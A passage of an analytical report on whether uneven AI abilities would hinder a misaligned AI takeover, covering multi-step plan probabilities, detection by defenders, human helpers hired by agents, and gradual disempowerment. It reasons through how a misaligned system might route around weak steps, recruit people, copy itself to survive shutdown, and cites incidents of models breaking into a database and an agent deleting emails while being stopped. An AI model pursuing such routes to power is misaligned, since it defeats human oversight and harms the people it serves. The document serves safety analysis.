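He also assumed that systems with different strengths would be hard to join. In his example, combining (100, 5, 5) with (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5), which has a power of 2,205, less than either original. A perfect combination would score (100, 100, 5) and have a power of 50,000. AI systems now routinely use other programs, so the assumption looks weaker than it did in 2014. But someone still has to decide which ability to rely on and when. A comment on the essay cites an explorer like Columbus, who had to divide his time between charming royal backers, inspecting ships and testing the crew. A system that is bad at these decisions would get less out of its specialist tools.

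### Wei Dai's objection from evolution

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected in the comments that evolution seems to favour generalists. If specialised minds were better, evolution should have filled the available niches with them. Instead, humans learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution had produced any creature specialised in either.

Armstrong took this to imply that a being with very low intelligence of one kind would lose to a more general one, so he chose to multiply the scores. His model was partly a reply. A specialist can still win under a rule that penalises weakness if extreme ability in one area is easy enough to acquire.

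Armstrong also doubted that evolution tells us much about AI. He thought humans are poor general intelligences by any measure not designed around people, so their success suggests that minimal understanding and planning can achieve a lot. Human societies also took a long time to build up their power by adding to earlier knowledge. Wei Dai replied that, if so, a species would cross the threshold for rapid technological growth while still not very intelligent, so intelligence well beyond the human level might not be hard to achieve. Armstrong thought this conclusion needed a stronger premise, that each further bit of understanding also achieves a lot.

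Wei Dai and Armstrong ended up with fairly similar views. Wei Dai came to think that narrow but dangerous intelligences may well be easier to build than general ones. He imagined a (100, 5, 5) system that was very good at taking power over people but stupid about what to do with it. Armstrong concluded that the most dangerous AI might combine an overwhelming advantage in one area with a bare minimum of general intelligence. This fits the weak claim. The strong claim also requires that the weakest abilities of actual AI systems are above that minimum, and we can't tell from the model where the minimum is.

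### A plan with twenty steps

Multiplication is easiest to interpret when the numbers are probabilities. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the system has a 95 per cent chance at each. Its chance of completing the plan is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the system can tell when a step has failed and try once more, and that the second try is independent of the first. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing the plan rises to:

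0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95

Finally, add one step at which the system is weak. It has a 20 per cent chance there and cannot try again:

0.95 × 0.20 ≈ 0.19

Nearly all of the risk of failure now comes from the weak step rather than the 20 ordinary ones. But if the system could make ten independent attempts at that step, it would succeed at least once about 89 per cent of the time, and its chance of completing the whole plan would be about 85 per cent. A weak ability therefore protects people most when the plan requires it and the system cannot keep trying.

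The philosopher Toby Ord used similar reasoning in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each stretch of a task, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that is 95 per cent reliable at each step would have about an 80 per cent chance of finishing a four-step task, but only about an even chance of finishing a 13-step one.

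Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on, which would make long plans less fragile than this calculation suggests. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that the data cannot show this. If some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail the hard ones early, leaving mostly easy ones, so the failure rate appears to decline even if it is constant within each task. Suppose each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time in half of all 20-step plans and 91 per cent of the time in the other half. The average is still 95 per cent, but about 48 per cent of the plans succeed instead of 36.

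The second try also helps less if it tends to fail for the same reason as the first. If the second try fails half the time after a first failure, the 20-step plan succeeds about 60 per cent of the time instead of 95. If it fails nine times in ten, the plan succeeds about 40 per cent of the time.

Asking a different AI model may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, so a reliable check, like the one Lean provides for proofs, could have picked out correct answers that the vote missed.

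### When a failure alerts an opponent

These calculations assume that nobody reacts to a failure. In a plan with 20 steps at 95 per cent each, the chance that at least one first attempt will fail is about 64 per cent. If an opponent notices every failure and stops the plan, the chance of success returns to 36 per cent. If the opponent notices half of the failures, the chance is about 59 per cent.

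An alarm can also make the remaining steps harder. Suppose defenders discover the plan after ten steps, prevent any second tries, and cut the system's chance of success at each later step from 95 to 80 per cent. Its chance of completing the last ten steps is then about 11 per cent. If nobody had noticed, that chance would have been about 60 per cent, even without second tries.

An opponent who knows the system well can steer it towards the things it does badly, as intermediate players did with the Go programs, and its weakest ability then matters most. Toner points out that nobody is trying to make the system fail when a scientist uses AI for research, whereas a military user faces an enemy with every reason to try. A takeover attempt would be more like the military case, so weaknesses that do little harm in ordinary work could be decisive. However, people would have to know about a weakness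 before they could use it, and the AI system could be studying their weaknesses too.

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, says that a system's best performance matters more when one success is enough, and its worst matters more when one failure can be catastrophic. In a conflict between an AI system and people, one exposed failure might end the system's bid for power, but people might have to stop every attempt. If a hundred independent attempts each had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 per cent.

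Each attempt that people notice gives them a reason to strengthen their defences, so the attempts are not independent. If each failure halved the next attempt's chance of success, the total chance of success would stay below 2 per cent however many attempts followed. AI systems would also be improving, so the outcome would depend on whether their capabilities or people's defences grew faster.

### Working around the weak ability

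An AI system may be able to get past a weak step with human help. The business professor Ethan Mollick describes an example in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* (2025). Researchers used the model GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are large summaries of medical evidence, in two days. The same work would have taken people about 12 years. The model was more accurate than human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These limits caused less than 1 per cent of the errors, but because of them an expert still had to handle the unusual cases.

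Mollick uses the example to argue that a system is only as good as its worst component, so even a small weakness can stop AI from replacing a person. The example also shows that a little human help may be enough. The bottleneck prevented full automation, but a person willing to deal with a few awkward cases could still get years of work done in days.

Toner expects people to keep compensating for AI's weaknesses in this way. She thinks that teams of humans and AI systems, which she calls centaurs, may stay useful for a long time, and that many powerful people will rely on AI advice. In her view, AI could remain uneven and still cause very disruptive change. The unevenness may help safety, because people could use some AI systems to monitor and constrain others. But people who follow an AI's advice can also act for it when it can't act itself, as the human followers do in Kokotajlo's takeover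 scenario.

In a related argument, Wei Dai had doubted that keeping AI narrow would make it safe. Even if a program can do only one dangerous thing and lacks general intelligence, he reasoned, the person using it supplies that intelligence.

Coey puts the benefit of dividing work into a simple formula. If a human has skill *h* and an AI system has skill *a* at each task, and the skills multiply, the best possible output is:

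max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ)

Suppose output is the product of the scores on three tasks. An AI scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and a human scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Alone, the AI produces about 0.16 and the human about 0.23. If the AI does the first two tasks and the human does the third, they produce about 0.73. Dividing the work this way works only when people can easily separate the tasks. Some jobs mix tasks AI does well with tasks it does badly, which makes its mistakes hard to isolate.

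However, people can reorganise jobs. Coey expects firms to break work into pieces that suit AI and to build new sequences of tasks in which AI is reliable at every step. AI would still be weak at some things, but the work would no longer require them. Electric lifts and ramps did something similar for machines that cannot climb stairs. A misaligned system might redesign its own plans in the same way, for instance by paying for access to a computer instead of tricking an employee. It could not avoid a step that every route to power requires.

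In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) explain why people might hand over even steps that AI does worse than they do. They describe a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, writes a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, the data scientist has to check only the finished report. Doing the analysis personally would interrupt that sequence and might require another check, so leaving it to AI may take less work overall, even if the data scientist would do it better.

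Their evidence fits this account, since the same kind of step is more likely to go to AI in a workflow where AI also does the neighbouring steps. The evidence is correlational, and a language model supplied the order of the tasks for many occupations, although the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. If Demirer and colleagues are right, AI's weakness at a task does not guarantee that a human will stay in charge of it. Their model also implies that change comes in jumps, because a small improvement in AI can make a longer run of unsupervised steps worthwhile.

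Mollick, too, expects sudden changes. He borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. AI models could already summarise a book well, but their slides were dull until image generation improved, and then they got better quickly. Other bottlenecks have little to do with intelligence. A drug trial needs patients and time even if AI found the drug quickly. A misaligned system could ignore regulators, but it would still have to wait for the results of physical tests.

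### Specialists and generalists

The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, but they didn't weaken his chess. Developers may likewise fix only the flaws that affect an AI system's job. Since nobody trains AI to conquer the world, an AI system that tried might be bad at much of the work.

A common reply is that companies do train AI systems in strategy, engineering, computer security and persuasion, because those skills are useful in business. These skills have far more in common with taking power than chess has with judging conspiracy theories. The reply is convincing for the skills it names, but less so for hiding from determined opponents or knowing when to revolt, which few jobs reward.

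Specialisation also makes it harder for one system to defeat everyone else. A champion triathlete would lose a relay race to a team made up of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. A misaligned generalist might similarly have to beat both humans and the specialised AI systems working for them. But misaligned systems could also form a team of specialists. AI models have also tended to improve at many tasks at once, so a generalist could overtake humans at most of the relevant skills without being the best AI at any of them. The number of well-behaved systems on the human side may then matter more than any one system's weaknesses.

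### The seven cases compared

The table applies the five questions from the start of the report to the seven cases. Its answers are judgements, and several would change for a different rival or route to power.

| Case and weakness | Short of an ideal or a rival? | Did power depend on it? | What made up for it, and who supplied it? | How many failures could the agent survive? | Could a rival use the weakness? |
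|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Working memory:** about four items | An ideal; other apes seem no better on most tasks | Yes, but four items were enough | Grouping, rehearsal and writing, from oneself and other people | Many | Other species could not |
| **Probability:** errors in judging odds | An ideal; birds also err | On everyday judgement, not on puzzles | Experience, copying and later statistics, from other people | Many | Other people could |
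| **Shared knowledge:** ignorance of each person alone | A rival, when outsiders met local people | Yes | Inherited methods, from the group | Many for a population, few for an expedition | Other species could not |
| **Institutions:** bias and forgetting | An ideal | Yes, in large organisations | Discussion, registration and checklists, from colleagues and editors | Many, at a cost to others | Other people could |
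| **Mexico:** no language, food or local knowledge | A rival | Yes | Interpreters, warriors and supplies, from allies and captives | Few | Yes; the Aztecs came close to winning |
| **AI proofs:** wrong steps | An ideal of error-free proof | Not directly | Lean, from human developers | Almost unlimited | There was no opponent |
| **AI break-ins:** poor judgement of what is real | Competent humans | Not for damage; probably for lasting control | Nothing reliable; reminders soon wore off | Several in tests; unknown in a real bid | Partly; people stopped some attempts |

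The conquest of Mexico is the only human case in the table in which a capable rival could study the weakness during a struggle for control, and the one in which the eventual winners came closest to losing everything. In the other human cases, people could fail many times and learn from one another without a rival planning around their mistakes. AI systems working on proofs have the same advantage to an extreme degree, which helps explain why they succeed so often and why their successes are such limited evidence about a conflict.

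### Where humans and AI differ

Weaknesses in memory and in judging probability mostly make people fall short of an ideal, and rival species often had the same weaknesses, whereas AI's capability gaps are tasks that it does worse than people do. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures AI's unevenness relative to people. It takes a model's score on a task, subtracts the human average and divides by the standard deviation of human scores. A model that was better or worse than humans by the same amount at everything would count as perfectly smooth.

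Their worked example compares two Google models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two standard deviations above human experts in mathematics and one standard deviation below the human average in a test of visual reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.3 standard deviations above the experts in mathematics and about 0.5 above the average in visual reasoning. Its abilities were still uneven, but it no longer had a capability gap on these two tests. The example doesn't show whether AI will soon close its other gaps, but Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that the simplest reading of recent trends is that AI will keep gaining skills.

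Morris and colleagues suggest that an AI system with very uneven abilities may be less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities, because it would need people to make up for its weaknesses. They offer this as an argument to test. They also warn that strong abilities in a few areas could transform society long before AI is good at everything.

People can also study AI, whereas no other species could study human errors. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) considers this difference a basic flaw in the comparison with apes. Chimpanzees have no science and cannot understand human politics even in outline. Humans have physics, economics and game theory, which would also apply to an advanced AI system. Vinding repeats the disputed claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, but this argument does not rely on it.

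However, someone can understand AI in general without knowing what a particular system is about to do. Anthropic could not have learned from economics that Mythos 5 was inside a real company's database.

Humans also had millennia to become dominant, with many chances to recover from failure. A sudden AI takeover would have to succeed within years or less, against people who were already powerful.

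AI systems also differ from early humans in depending on their rival, people, for the things they run on. Early humans needed food and land, but gorillas could not withdraw them. People own the chips, supply the electricity and grant access to the internet, and in 2026 both AISI and Anthropic cut off access after their models misbehaved. This protection could weaken over time. A hospital or bank that relied on AI for everything would find it hard to switch the AI off, and a system that had copied itself elsewhere might survive if its developer shut it down.

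Copies of one model also share many of their errors. People share errors too, as the Monty Hall problem shows, but their mistakes seem to vary more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three leading models from different companies on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Copies of a single model probably vary even less than these three models did, but they do not behave identically, as Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 attack showed.

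Humans rose to dominance once, and only the winners left accounts of it. Nobody can rerun that history with slightly worse human memory or a cleverer rival to see which weaknesses would have prevented human dominance.

### What favours the strong claim

AI has several advantages that early humans lacked. An AI system can work much faster than a person, which is most useful when an opponent has to react. A commenter on Armstrong's essay compares a boxer with twice the normal stamina, who would win after a long fight, to one who moves twice as fast and might never take a punch. However, speed does not supply a missing ability, and another commenter was not worried about chicken minds running a thousand times faster.

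The ability to run many copies of an AI system may matter more than a weakness in one of its abilities. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a repost of the AI Impacts essay, argues that a single system somewhat smarter than a person would not get far alone. It cites the Manhattan Project, which needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Commenters replied that a company could run a great many copies of one model. They also expect the copies to coordinate better than employees, who have their own interests and tend to leak secrets.

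That reply to the point about von Neumann is good, but it is weaker where all the copies have the same gap. The essay also argues that the fair comparison is between AI systems and humans with their own AI tools. If people can use tools with the same strengths, a misaligned system's advantage will be smaller, at least for large tasks where people have time to consult those tools.

Many people are also willing to fill AI's gaps for money. In February 2026, Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical work. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when it was running low. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads on the site. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 active postings later that month, offering about 12,000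 places for workers, so Semafor's figure may have counted places rather than ads.

The postings had drawn about 51,000 applications. About a third of the postings had come through channels designed for software, but people can use those channels too, so this does not prove that AI agents wrote them. Only 37 postings were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no recorded worker. Willing workers were easy to find, but the site gives little evidence that AI agents can get complicated jobs done through them. Tlaxcala gave Cortés far more help than delivery workers could, because it had its own reasons to fight the war to the end.

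*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues that people might also give that kind of support to a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI). Some might openly help it because they preferred its goals or expected to profit, while governments ignored warnings or ordered companies to drop safety measures. An AI system only slightly better than humans might then win without a brilliant plan. The essay supports this with real blunders, such as when an agent used by the AI safety director at Meta deleted her emails while she tried to stop it.

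Such stories show that capable organisations can be careless, but not how people would respond to an AI system that was visibly attacking them. One commenter hopes that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations much more careful. Another points out that a disaster well short of human extinction could destroy the chip factories that AI development depends on. The essay is right that how capable an AI system needs to be depends on how well people resist it, so the strong claim cannot be settled by a fixed list of the system's weaknesses.

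### A gradual loss of control

Nobody planned the human rise over other animals. People cleared forests, kept livestock and built towns for their own purposes, and other species lost control of their future as a result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes what looks like a similarly unplanned process, and argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power.

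The argument starts with the dependence of economies and governments on people. Workers spend their wages, so companies have reason to make what people want. States rely on citizens for taxes and labour, so they have reason to listen to them. If AI does most of the work, these reasons weaken. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that does not, and a state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need of its citizens. Economic power can then influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

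The 20-step calculation applies poorly to this kind of process. No system has to complete a long plan without being caught, and failures at one company don't necessarily stop adoption at another. The abilities that matter are the ones that make AI worth using, which are often its strongest.

AI's weak abilities could still slow the process. As long as firms need people for some essential tasks, those people can earn money, refuse to cooperate and bargain. A lasting weakness could therefore protect human influence better in a gradual transition than in a sudden attack, where an AI system might need human help only once. But work by Demirer and colleagues suggests that firms may give AI some of the tasks people do better, simply because it already does the tasks around them. The protection depends on how important the remaining human work is and on whether the people doing it can act together.

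*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might keep essential roles indefinitely. After a string of AI failures, governments might also reserve those roles for people by law, even where AI could do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down such resistance, but that depends on whether countries and companies can agree on limits.

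The comparison with other animals also leaves out that people are building AI systems, decide where to use them and can still change course, whereas gorillas did not build human society and had no say in how it grew. People may find it hard to change course together, especially if each step brings a profit and the loss of influence becomes obvious only later, as it did for the Tlaxcalans.
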